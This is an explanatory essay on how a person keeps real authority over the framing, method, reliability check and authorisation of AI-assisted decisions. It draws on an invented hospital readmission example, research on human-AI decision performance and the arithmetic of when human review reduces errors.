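# Decisional governance: keeping a person in charge of the question, the method and the action when AI assists a decision

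## What decisional governance means, and why a human in the loop may not have it

Decisional governance is a person's effective authority over a decision in which an AI system assists. It has four parts. Framing means setting the question, the goals, the constraints, the options to consider and the test of success. Method choice means choosing the data, the kind of analysis and the tool, including whether to use AI at all. The reliability check means finding out whether an output is accurate enough to act on. Authorisation means committing to a course of action and taking responsibility for it. "Decisional governance" is not an established term, and its meaning overlaps with much of what is meant by related terms such as human in command, decision rights, framing sovereignty and cognitive governance.

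An invented example shows why the four points need separating. A hospital manager wants to cut readmissions, meaning patients returning to a hospital bed within 30 days of going home. She asks for help from an AI agent, an AI system that plans a series of steps and carries them out with tools, with little human input between steps. The agent goes through the patient records and produces a list of recently discharged patients for the nurses to telephone. The manager reads the list and approves it. She took part in the decision and could have said no, but whether she governed it depends mostly on what happened before the list reached her.

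*Human-controllable AI* (2025), a paper on meaningful human control of AI systems, treats human authority as effective only if human choices shape the outcome. In its example, a physician who disputes a diagnostic tool's conclusion must be able to change the result without the software overruling her. The paper divides human agency into the power to define a system's goals and the final say over crucial choices. These powers cover the start and end of a decision, but in between someone has to choose a method and someone has to check the output. A physician's right to overrule a diagnosis is of little use if she cannot tell whether the diagnosis is sound. Economists draw a related distinction between formal authority, the recognised right to decide, and real authority, which is effective control over the decision, whoever holds the right.

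Management researchers have reached a similar view. MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (CISR) calls the division of decisions between people and AI "decision rights". It advises leaders to adjust AI's role according to how ambiguous and risky a decision is, starting well before final approval, when the decision is framed, and continuing through acting on it and learning from the outcome.

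### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Most policy on human oversight uses different terms, which describe a person's position relative to an automated process. A human in the loop must take part in each decision, usually by approving or rejecting an AI output. A human on the loop monitors a system that acts by itself, and can step in. A human in command decides whether, when and for what an organisation uses an AI system.

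The usual reference for the three terms is the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which its High-Level Expert Group on AI presented on 8 April 2019. The guidelines set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI. One is human agency and oversight, and the guidelines name the three arrangements as ways to meet it.

It did not coin the terms. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) had already sorted robotic weapons into three types. In-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force only on a human command, on-the-loop weapons do so under an operator who can override them, and out-of-the-loop weapons need no human involvement. "Human in command" had already been used in civilian policy, when the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, called for it in an opinion on AI adopted on 31 May 2017 (EESC, 2017). In the EESC's press release, *Artificial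 Intelligence*, the committee's rapporteur, Catelijne Muller, explained that beyond technical control, people should also decide "if, when and how" AI enters daily life.

Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Let Me Take Over* that a human in the loop influences every decision cycle, which can create a bottleneck, and that she may lack the information or options to influence it well. A human on the loop can watch several assembly robots at once, but only if she keeps track of their state and surroundings. She must also trust them enough to avoid intervening constantly, but not so much that she never intervenes. People in command set the conditions under which a system operates and decide how to evaluate it and what sanctions follow.

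Human in command comes closest to decisional governance, but people can be in command without having it. *Establishing and evaluating trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the terms with cases from medicine. A physician who reviews the diagnoses an AI system suggests, and then decides on the treatment, is in the loop. The paper's example of humans in command is a regulatory body that sets ethical guidelines for AI in healthcare, far removed from decisions about any particular patient. Likewise, the board of the invented hospital is in command of the agent in the sense that it decided to buy it and what staff may use it for. But the board has not decided what counts as a readmission worth preventing, and perhaps nobody has.

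Methnani and colleagues argue that human presence is not enough for meaningful control, because a person may see too little to influence the process rationally, or may control one part of it but have no influence on other equally important parts. They hold that control is meaningful only if the system responds to the relevant moral reasons and its decisions can be traced back to an individual who knows of her responsibility and accepts it. An opinion piece about government agencies on FedScoop, a news site for US federal technology staff, makes the point more bluntly. *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* warns that a reviewer can satisfy the formal requirement while lacking the information, expertise, time or institutional support to challenge the system. It argues that governance begins with procurement and clear lines of authority, and that somebody must have the power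 to suspend the system. The piece offers no data, but it accurately identifies a gap in terms such as "human in the loop", which place a person in a process without specifying how much of the decision is hers.

### Who does the work and who governs it

Ru (2026) argues in *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* that a person's authority can change independently of how much of the work a machine takes over. Ru separates the "execution locus", meaning who carries out an operation such as searching, calculating or drafting, from "cognitive governance", meaning who sets the goals and criteria, decides the next step and when to stop, and makes the final judgement.

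A person can delegate nearly all the labour to an AI system and still govern the decision. The system may retrieve the information, generate the content and perform the calculations while the person determines the problem, the standard of evidence, the stopping point and the conclusion. The reverse case is easier to miss. A person may do much of the work herself and yet accept the problem, the criteria and the direction of action from the AI system. For example, the hospital manager might spend a week reading patient files by hand and scoring each patient on five risk factors that the agent proposed on the first morning. A log of the week would show very little AI activity, but the agent decided how the patients would be assessed. Unless she examined the five factors and judged for herself that they were the right ones, she has only carried out the agent's method.

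The amount of AI use is therefore a poor guide to who is in charge. In Ru's example, two people each use an AI system ten times, one to polish the language of a text and the other to generate its central argument. Even when two people follow the same steps, reading an AI draft and then submitting it, one may judge the draft by standards she had settled independently while the other adopts the standards that came with it.

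Ru also distinguishes the local control that any operation requires from the higher-order governance of what the activity is for. The distinction matters for agents because they make many small choices that nobody wants to approve one by one. The hospital's agent exercises local control when it picks the order in which to open the files. But if it decides whether a patient who comes back for a planned second operation counts as "readmitted", it is defining part of the question. Both choices look like minor steps in the agent's log, and no general rule separates them, so someone has to know the purpose of the work to see that the second belongs to the manager.

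Ru's work is a theoretical framework, and the evidence behind this part of it is thin. Ru presents cognitive governance as a working concept and did not coin the phrase. Zhu and colleagues had used it in a survey of how people offload thinking to AI, which relied on self-reports and could show only associations. Ru says the case for the framework would be weaker if measures of who governs, taken alongside the other features of how people organise their work with AI, predicted nothing beyond what the amount of use, the task and the person's ability already predict. The distinction between doing and governing doesn't depend on that result, because a person can logically do either without the other. Ru's concept differs from decisional governance in that it concerns thinking, so its final judgement is about what is true or best supported. Committing a hospital to a course of action is a further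 step, and an analyst who is satisfied with the answer may have no right to take it.

### Supervising a decision and making it

Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, distinguishes supervisory from constitutive human involvement. In the usual human-in-the-loop design, an AI system produces a substantive recommendation and a person then approves or rejects it. Li calls this supervisory because the person checks the quality of work that is already complete. Involvement is constitutive when the person performs the task by exercising the judgement, interpreting the norms, dealing with the people concerned and answering for the result, while the AI system supplies analysis, scenarios and drafts. Li calls this arrangement "human-in-the-lead".

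The argument for the distinction uses the case of an oncologist planning treatment for a 72-year-old with stage III lung cancer and two other conditions, whose family disagrees about the goals of care. If an AI system gives her a finished plan, she can check the doses against a guideline. But to find out whether the plan is right for this patient, she must learn what the patient understands and wants, and whether a daughter who insists on aggressive treatment is expressing the patient's wishes or her own grief. In Li's terms, she has to re-perform the judgement that the system has presented as finished. She does so with less information than went into the plan and under institutional pressure to let it stand. She may also need to discard the question the plan answers, but an approval screen only lets her say yes or no.

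Li still supports supervision for well-specified tasks with occasional hard cases, such as spam filtering. To distinguish these from tasks that supervision does not suit, Li borrows a contrast from the organisational theorist Karl Weick. More data helps with uncertainty, where people lack information, but it does not resolve equivocality, where people have the same information and disagree about what it means.

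Li also claims that no model will ever automate tasks of the second sort, but the distinction between supervising and deciding does not depend on that prediction. Even if an AI system wrote better treatment plans than any oncologist, signing the plan would still differ from using it as advice while deciding with the family. Only in the second case would the oncologist have governed the question as well as the answer. A harder problem for Li is that being "in the lead" can mean as little as being "in the loop". An oncologist who writes every word of the plan herself, but starts from the AI system's three options and its criteria for ranking them, is like Ru's busy person, working within a frame she did not set. Conversely, a reviewer with enough time, access to the underlying data and her own criteria can sometimes reopen a decision properly. The design makes governance easier or harder, but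 neither guarantees it nor rules it out.

### The trouble with the loop metaphor

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would rather not use the loop metaphor for most decision systems. They trace it to engineering work on remote control by Sheridan and colleagues. One diagram from that work shows a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them through a controller, with a circuit that lets a human monitor, operate or reprogram it from a distance. Information flows one way round the circuit and instructions flow back, so the human is in a loop. Wilson and colleagues say that most decision systems lack the return path. Their information comes from many sources, and nobody routinely expects the outcome to be reported back to each one.

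The phrase "in the loop" is also confusing because it has an everyday meaning. Keeping a colleague in the loop means keeping her informed, usually without expecting her to act, whereas a control loop exists to change what a machine does. A supplier who advertises a "human in the loop" can therefore suggest that a person has control when that person is only kept informed. Wilson and colleagues call this "humanwashing", after greenwashing, which means using language to present a system in the best possible light without disclosing its possible downsides. They also see a legal incentive for it, since some protections in European data law apply only to decisions that a machine makes alone.

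They advise anyone who meets the phrase "human in the loop" to ask first whether it refers to training or to use. People who repeatedly correct a model while it learns are in a real loop, but that loop was designed to improve the model, not to provide oversight. If the phrase refers to a system in use, they suggest asking what effect the person has on the decisions and whether anyone has evidence of it, because a person with no evident effect is a sign of humanwashing.

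The engineering half of this argument is weaker for AI agents than for systems that issue a single recommendation, because an agent that schedules calls, reads the nurses' notes afterwards and reorders the next day's list does close a loop. The criticism of the language still holds, because putting a manager in that loop doesn't specify the manager's powers. Wilson and colleagues suggest it is more informative to specify whether the machine makes its suggestion before or after the person has formed a view, whether it acts unless someone halts it or waits for an instruction, what the person can see, and when she can intervene. A hospital that put these details in writing would have described its oversight without needing the word "loop".

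### Four phases of a managerial decision

Most of the argument so far is conceptual, but Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis, in *Dancing with the algorithm*, asked managers how they keep their autonomy when AI assists their decisions. They invited 1,256 top managers at large companies in Italy and obtained 122 usable interviews, each a set of e-mailed answers to ten open questions. Two focus groups, one of academics and one of senior managers, then discussed the results. Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis sorted the answers into four phases, which they call frame, evaluate, commit and enact. The phases come from earlier research on decision-making, so the interviews add detail to them but do not independently confirm them.

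The phases line up with the four points of authority only in part:

| Phase | What people do in it | Corresponding point of authority |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Scope the problem; select and configure the inputs | Framing, and the data side of method choice |
| Evaluate | Compare options; interpret and test the evidence | Reliability check, and the analysis side of method choice |
| Commit | Choose, authorise and give reasons | Authorisation |
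| Enact | Carry out the choice, monitor it and learn from it | Oversight of what the person authorised |

Because choosing the method is not one of these four steps, a manager who thinks in them could complete all four without asking whether AI was the right tool. This is a reason to keep method choice as a separate point.

Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis coin the term "framing sovereignty" for the human capacity to define, at the start of a decision, what is relevant, at what level of detail and within what scope, before an algorithm's defaults become fixed. Some of their respondents deliberately protect this capacity. One wrote that AI "assists, but doesn't define, the issue". Another summed up the division of labour as "AI advises, we decide", which could still be true if people controlled only the last step, because it leaves out who chose the question that the advice answers. Cristofaro and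 Bañón-Gomis use "symbolic autonomy" for autonomy that a manager retains in principle while the earlier phases of the decision constrain it in practice.

The study is better evidence of what managers believe they do than of what they control. The answers are retrospective self-reports from senior people, nearly nine in ten of whom described their experience with AI as advanced, and few executives will tell a researcher that AI controls how their department is run. Cristofaro and Bañón-Gomis acknowledge the limits of retrospective self-reports. They come close to acknowledging this reluctance too, suggesting that as AI systems improve, managers may feel more need to defend their autonomy while their actual influence declines.

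### The manager and the call list

If the hospital manager only approves the final call list, she controls whether the nurses make the calls and perhaps whether one or two names come off. By then the agent has already chosen telephone calls as the remedy, rather than, say, home visits or a clearer explanation of the medicines at discharge. It has also chosen which returns to hospital count, which records to read, how to rank the patients and how good a ranking is good enough. She cannot rescue a patient it ranked too low, because that patient is not on her screen. If she governs all four points, she first says what she wants, such as fewer avoidable returns without discouraging ill patients from coming back, and which remedies the hospital could afford. She decides whether the problem calls for an AI ranking or whether the ward nurses already know whom to ring, and if she wants a ranking,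 which records the agent may use. Before she relies on the list, she says what test result would make her drop it, then has someone test it against what happened to earlier patients. Finally, she authorises the calls in her own name and keeps the power to stop them.

The manager can do all of this without opening a patient file. The agent can suggest remedies she had not thought of, write the analysis, run the test she asked for and draft the nurses' instructions, and she can adopt any of its suggestions she finds good. A colleague watching both versions of the story might notice no difference, because both end with her approving a list.

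## Deciding which decisions a person should govern, and how closely

Giving a person the final say can make decisions worse. If the hospital's agent is better than the manager at predicting which patients will return, the names she adds and removes may do patients more harm than good. Experiments support this objection, so an organisation needs an answer to it before deciding where its people should have authority.

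In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people to predict how US high-school students had scored in a national maths test. Just over half of the participants were students at ETH Zurich. Participants saw nine facts about each high-school student, such as favourite subject and family background. They could choose to receive recommendations from a statistical model or from another person, and they knew that both were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while the other could adjust it first.

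The first group chose the model 66% of the time, and the freedom to adjust raised that share by 7 percentage points. But it also lowered accuracy. Predictions missed the true result by 17.4 percentiles on average when nobody could change them and by 18.0 when people could. Participants changed 63% of the recommendations, so rubber-stamping did not cause the drop. They intervened in the wrong places, adjusting 60% of the worst recommendations (those at least 26 percentiles off) but 64% of the others, and they made smaller changes to the bad ones they did adjust. People who could adjust were nevertheless more confident in the predictions they submitted.

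The loss was small, and the participants were novices who had no information about the students beyond what the model had. A very wrong recommendation probably concerned a student whose score was surprising given the nine facts, and nothing on the screen would have revealed that. Participants also never learned how their predictions had turned out. A ward nurse who knows that a patient lives alone and can't read the labels on his medicines is better able to spot a bad recommendation. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the power to override does not improve decisions by itself, but weaker evidence about reviewers with knowledge of their own.

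### What the larger body of experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Differences are given as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). The loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose among fixed options. When the AI alone was better than the person alone, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI. When the person alone was better, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than the person.

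Those experiments are now dated, and they mostly involved older kinds of AI. Even among them, the average effect was not stable. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, reports that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022–23. The team behind the 2024 analysis has since repeated it for generative AI, using AI agents to find, read and code the studies. The October 2026 run, reported in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), drew on 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the first analysis. People with AI again outperformed people alone (g = 0.53) and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

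The second figure rests on only 54 experiments, because few researchers test the AI by itself. It shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers but remains clearly negative. Peer review takes time, so most of these experiments probably tested models much less capable than those of late 2026. If AI has improved faster than its users since then, the gap may have widened.

Both analyses suggest that results may depend on how people and AI share the work. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving AI input, and only three experiments assigned separate subtasks to each in advance. In the 2026 analysis, some division of labour was associated with better results, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that other features of those experiments may explain this. In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) found 17 recurring roles for language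 models in 113 papers on decision-making, and used clinical cases to show that the choice of role can change a model's output.

Feedback may matter too, because a reviewer who never finds out whether her overrides were right has little chance of learning when to make them. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and finds tentative evidence that human–AI combinations did somewhat better in studies that told participants how their decisions had turned out. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when participants also got this feedback and with losses when they did not.

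Medical trials show how much the way clinicians work with AI can matter. The review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points above the physicians without it. *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial with 70 clinicians, used a more structured method in which the clinician and the AI each made a diagnosis and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians reached 85% accuracy when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave its opinion second, compared with 75% using their usual resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from either AI-assisted result. The structured method helped the clinicians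 a good deal, but there was no sign that they did better than the AI alone.

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) found contrary evidence in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, where groups that combined people and AI made the best diagnoses. But these groups pooled many judgements, which can succeed where giving one person a veto fails.

Professional forecasters used to be clearly better than AI, but their lead has almost disappeared. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a lead of 0.26 points for that summer, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie, although four of the ten professionals still beat every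 individual bot. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on a separate benchmark. In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

An organisation can therefore no longer assume that even an excellent forecaster will improve a good bot's forecast by changing it. She might, if she and the bot tend to make errors on different questions. Whether review helps depends on which outputs the reviewer changes, and simple arithmetic gives the exact condition.

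### When review lowers the number of errors

Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and puts right, and f the share of correct outputs that she wrongly changes. Without review, the error rate is e. With review, it is the errors she misses plus the errors she introduces:

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

This is smaller than e only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f

If an AI gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, a reviewer who corrects 40% of the errors but spoils 5% of the 900 correct outputs will remove 40 errors and add 45, raising the total to 105. She would have to catch more than 45% of the AI's errors to reduce the total at this rate of false alarms.

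The required catch rate is f × (1 − e) / e, which climbs quickly as the AI improves. For a reviewer who spoils 5% of correct outputs:

| AI's error rate | Share of errors the reviewer must catch |
|---|---|
| 20% | More than 20% |
| 10% | More than 45% |
| 5% | More than 95% |
| 2% | Impossible: she adds errors even if she catches every one |

When the AI's error rate is below about 4.8%, this reviewer can only do harm. A reviewer who was useful last year can therefore be harmful this year, even if she is no worse at her job, because the hospital bought a better model.

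In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, adding a person to the AI lowered accuracy on one task and raised it on another. The AI alone was right 73% of the time on both. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's advice, so for every 100 reviews they replaced four more correct AI answers with wrong ones than the reverse. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so they corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 pictures, or 63%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

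By the same calculation, the reviewer does better if she checks only the cases more likely to contain errors. Suppose a warning sign, such as missing data, picks out 200 of the 1,000 cases, and these contain 60 of the 100 errors. If she reviews only those, she removes 24 errors and introduces 7, so the total falls to 83. Reviewing all 1,000 cases would take five times as much work and leave more errors than no review at all.

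Her catch rate also depends on her workload. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) models a reviewer with limited hours. Once there are more outputs than she can examine properly, she either skips some or examines each less thoroughly, and more errors escape. The paper cites evidence that patent examiners whose promotion left them fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, and that those patents were less likely to be valid. At three minutes per patient, the hospital manager would need ten hours to judge 200 names. If she has one hour, the hospital should not count on the catch rate she showed in a careful trial.

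Review also costs money. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule that includes the cost. Write q for the chance that an output is correct, r for the chance that it is wrong after review, k for the cost of a review and L for the loss from an error. Review then pays only if

q < 1 − r − k/L

If review is free, this reduces to the condition above. With a better reviewer, who catches 60% of the errors and still spoils 5% of correct outputs, the errors in the example fall from 100 to 85. Preventing those 15 errors takes 1,000 reviews, so review is worthwhile only if an error costs more than about 67 times as much as a review. Because a misread payment costs more than a misspelt name, the two need different confidence thresholds.

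The error rate that justifies a full check can be low when errors are serious and checking is reliable. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which an AI model reviewed AI-written drafts. Checking a whole draft took 27 minutes and a missed error wasted ten hours, so a full check saved time on average whenever more than 4.5% of drafts were faulty. The reviewing model mostly checked either nothing or the whole draft, and it switched between the two near that rate. A full check caught every planted error in this test, but few human reviewers could promise the same.

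### What a count of errors leaves out

An output is wrong only by some standard, so counting errors presupposes a goal. Vaccaro and colleagues limit their conclusion to the kinds of performance that researchers chose to measure. Even if the maths-score model predicted perfectly, its predictions would not show whether a college should admit students by predicted score. Forecasting tournaments also begin after the framing is done, since Metaculus writes the questions and the rules for settling them. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), an essay by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, suggests that the real difficulty may be using forecasts rather than producing accurate ones.

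This is a strong argument for human authority over framing, because no accuracy score can show that a hospital should care more about frail patients than about bed numbers. It gives little support to case-by-case review. Once the manager has decided what the list is for, anyone can ask whether her edits serve that purpose, and the break-even condition fully applies to them. Reading individual cases can reveal that the goal was badly stated, but for that she needs a varied sample of cases and the power to change the goal, not a veto over every name.

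Some errors also do more harm than others. In the first example, the reviewer removed 40 errors and introduced 45, but her review reduced the total harm if each error she removed would have done more than 1.125 times the harm of each one she introduced. Such differences can justify case-by-case review, provided that the reviewer catches the more harmful errors. Sele and Chugunova, however, found that participants were least likely to change the recommendations that were furthest from correct.

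Whether a person's review is worthwhile can depend on the design of the screen. The hospital manager can only strike names off the agent's list, so at best she saves a nurse an unnecessary call, and at worst she leaves a patient in danger without one. A reviewer who looked at patients just below the cut-off, and could only add names, would at best get a call to a patient in danger and at worst give a nurse an unnecessary one. How to weigh a missed patient against an unnecessary call is a value judgement, so the manager should make it when she frames the task. Often the hospital can then build that weighting into the ranking and get the benefit without a reviewer.

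The last reply is that accountability is valuable in itself. Sele and Chugunova list preserving human agency and accountability among the legal reasons for a human monitor, along with quality control. Their participants also favored monitoring. When asked how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), their average answer was 75. They may not have known that monitoring could lower accuracy, or they may have thought it worthwhile even so.

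Accountability is a reason for a person to set the goal, choose the system and have the power to stop it, because a person can answer for those choices. It is a reason for a person to review each case only in some kinds of decision. A patient refused treatment may reasonably want a doctor who has considered her case and can give reasons, even if a machine would make slightly fewer mistakes. Nobody has a similar reason to want a manager to have read a call list. And if a reviewer lacks the time or knowledge to catch errors, her signature lets the organisation blame her for decisions that nobody controls.

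### Sorting decisions by ambiguity and risk

The arithmetic assumes that outputs are right or wrong, which many decisions do not allow. MIT CISR offers a way of sorting them. Its AI Decision Matrix, from 2026, draws on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies. Ambiguity is low when the data clearly determine the answer and high when several readings are reasonable. Risk is the harm from getting the decision wrong, including how hard it is to reverse. The two dimensions give four types of decision, and for each the matrix describes who frames it, who acts and who learns from the outcome:

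| Type | Frame | Act | Learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine: low ambiguity, low risk | People codify it in advance | AI | AI, with a human process owner watching for patterns |
| Consequential: low ambiguity, high risk | People set the risk tolerance, trade-offs and limits | AI, with people monitoring and handling exceptions | A human risk owner with authority to change the system |
| Exploratory: high ambiguity, low risk | People and AI together, as the work develops | AI, with people monitoring | The people or teams using the AI |
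| Strategic: high ambiguity, high risk | A human executive sponsor | People, with AI support | The human executive sponsor |

Most of the examples come from One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company with more than 50 AI agents. Sorting customers into marketing audiences is routine. Answering customers in its app, where agents resolve over 60% of questions, is consequential. One NZ's leaders ruled that the company must never get a customer's price wrong, and they use that limit to decide which customer interactions need a person. Generating campaign ideas is exploratory, and balancing demand against network capacity is strategic. Every agent has a named business owner, who answers for its results but does not have to approve each transaction. The chief financial officer owns an agent that reconciles accounts, while a finance specialist looks after it day to day.

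The matrix fits the experiments well. The accuracy objection is strongest where ambiguity is low, and there the matrix puts people in charge of the limits and exceptions rather than every case. Where ambiguity is high, people may not agree on what counts as an error, so e, c and f have no settled values and the objection is much weaker. But the interviews record what executives think is sensible, and don't compare companies that follow the matrix with companies that don't.

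In the hospital example, the question was strategic before the agent framed it, because it was ambiguous and the stakes were high. Framed as "Whom should the nurses call?", it looks consequential, with a definite answer in the data and serious harm if that answer is wrong. An agent can therefore move a question into a part of the matrix where people supervise less, simply by framing it. To prevent this, the manager should classify the decision before any system has worked on it, and classify its parts separately. She and her clinical colleagues should define the goal. The ranking can then count as consequential, the order of calls within a morning as routine, and drafts of what the nurses might say as exploratory.

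The matrix, like the four phases of a managerial decision, has no separate place for choosing a method. Its "act" column covers everything from gathering information to carrying out the choice, so it needs dividing too.

A decision can also move from one category to another over time, so somebody has to notice the change and reclassify it. One NZ's marketing teams began with AI-written content and are now developing campaigns that agents run from end to end, which MIT CISR describes as a shift from exploratory towards strategic decisions.

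### Moving authority as evidence accumulates

One NZ introduces agents to small groups of customers first. Its marketing teams check AI-generated audiences before a launch, but may stop checking as their confidence grows. Confidence is an imprecise guide, and some researchers have tried to replace it with a rule.

Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, treats authority as a weight between 0 and 1. The organisation acts on a blend of the AI's recommendation and a reference recommendation from a process that it has validated independently:

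action = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

If an AI agent puts a patient's risk of readmission at 40% and the hospital's existing score puts it at 20%, giving the AI's estimate a weight of 0.25 produces a combined estimate of 25%, and a weight of 0.75 produces 35%. The weight depends on the AI's record in validation, how uncertain and unstable the organisation's picture of its situation is, and how much harm could follow from acting on that picture. The AI's stated confidence is only something to evaluate, because a system can be confident but unreliable.

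Dixon compared this policy with five simpler ones, including a fixed weight and a confidence threshold, in simulations. It did best when the AI was fragile, improving or good. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that pulled decisions straight back towards the reference did better. The simulations scored every policy by the objective that Dixon's policy is designed to maximise, so its success is not very surprising. Blending also suits quantities, such as the size of an investment, better than choices like whether to operate. It needs a reference that remains usable, and the hospital will lose its reference if its nurses stop forming their own view of who is at risk.

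*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) instead has people audit only some decisions. Its rule adjusts the auditing as errors come to light, to hold the share of decisions that are both wrong and unaudited to a target. If the AI makes few enough errors, it meets the target without any audits. But the target doesn't cover correct decisions that an auditor wrongly changes, so the organisation still has to measure f.

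The matrix assigns authority by the kind of decision and takes little account of how good a particular system is. Adaptive rules assign authority mainly by how well the system performs, and they work only where outcomes can be used to check who was right. They suit the hospital's ranking of patients, but accurate rankings, however many, would not entitle the agent to define the goal. Even for the ranking, a person has to choose the target, the penalty for risk and the evidence that would justify a change.

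The evidence will also be harder to interpret than it seems. If the agent ranks a patient first, a nurse phones her and she stays well, the manager can't tell from the patient's record whether the call helped or she would have stayed well without it. Before giving the agent more authority, the manager could have it rank patients who went home before the calls began, and compare its list with the one the nurses would have made.

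## Setting the question

If the hospital manager compares the two lists, she will learn whether the agent or the nurses are better at predicting who comes back, but not whether anyone should be predicting that. Somebody decided that earlier, when they turned the aim of cutting readmissions into a request for a ranked list, and everyone has taken the decision for granted since.

Framing comes first because the other choices depend on it. If the question is "Who is most likely to return?", the relevant evidence is whatever predicts a return, such as age, diagnosis and earlier admissions. The options are different sets of patients to call, and a list succeeds if the patients on it come back more often than the rest. With the same patients and records, the manager could instead ask why patients come back. The evidence would then include what they understood when they went home, one option would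 be to rewrite the discharge instructions, and success would be a fall in returns.

### Two questions, two lists

Some invented figures show how much can depend on the question. The nurses have time for 200 calls. When the agent is asked who is most likely to return, it selects 200 patients who each have a 40% chance of returning. They are so ill that a call lowers their risk only to 38%. The hospital should expect 80 of them to return without the calls and 76 with them, so the calls avoid 4 readmissions.

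Another 200 patients have a 20% risk. Many of them are confused about their medicines or have no follow-up appointment, and a nurse can fix either problem by phone. A call lowers their risk to 12%. The agent would have selected these patients if the manager had asked whom a call would help most.

| Question | Risk without a call | Risk with a call | Expected returns without calls | Expected returns with calls | Readmissions avoided |
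|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is most likely to return? | 40% | 38% | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| Whom would a call help most? | 20% | 12% | 40 | 24 | 16 |

Asking the first question leads to 12 avoidable readmissions, even though the agent answers it correctly. The risk estimates in the example are exact, so a better predictive model would not help. Careful review would not help either, because a manager who reads all 200 files will find that every patient really is at high risk. By the list's own standard, there are no errors to correct. If she removes a name, the call goes at best to the next patient in the same ranking, who is probably just as hard to help.

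A test on past data could even mislead her. Suppose the hospital tries both lists on patients who went home before the calls began. Of the 200 patients on the first list, 80 came back, compared with 40 of the 200 on the second. The first list looks twice as good if she judges the lists by how many of their patients came back.

If p is a patient's risk without a call and p′ the risk with one, answering the first question means ranking patients by p, and answering the second means ranking them by p − p′. The rankings agree whenever calls help high-risk patients most. If a call removed a quarter of anyone's risk, patients at 40% would gain 10 percentage points and patients at 20% would gain 5, so the manager could use either question. Whether the framing matters here therefore depends on how much calls reduce the risk of different patients, which a risk score does not measure.

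The second question is harder to answer. The hospital already records who came back, but to learn what a call achieves, it would have to call some patients and not others, preferably at random, and compare the two groups. The estimates would be rough, but the second list does better as long as calls lower its patients' risk by more than 2 points, a quarter of the 8 in the example. A manager who knows nothing yet about the effect of calls might still reasonably start with risk, provided she remembers that it is a stand-in for that effect.

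### Solving the wrong problem

Statisticians commonly distinguish two kinds of error, seeing an effect that isn't there and missing one that is. Mitroff and Featheringham (1974), in *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, defined a third, the probability of solving the wrong problem. They proposed to treat it precisely by examining how the value of a situation changes with the way the problem is represented. In the hospital example, the value is 4 under one representation and 16 under the other. However, the calculation needs a set of representations to compare, so it can't account for a question that nobody has thought of.

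A disappointing result does not necessarily show what went wrong. Mitroff and Bonoma (1978), in *Psychological Assumptions, Experimentation, and Real World Problems*, explain why with an argument from Pierre Duhem, a historian of science. A prediction follows from a hypothesis together with many background assumptions, so if the prediction fails, we can conclude only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false. Suppose the nurses make their 200 calls and readmissions hardly fall. The manager had assumed that the ranking finds high-risk patients, that the nurses reach them and that a call helps people like them. At least one of these assumptions may be wrong, and she may well suspect the ranking, since it is the part with an accuracy score. She could then spend a year improving a model that was already right. Mitroff and Bonoma conclude that researchers may need a method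 for uncovering assumptions even more than they need methods for designing experiments.

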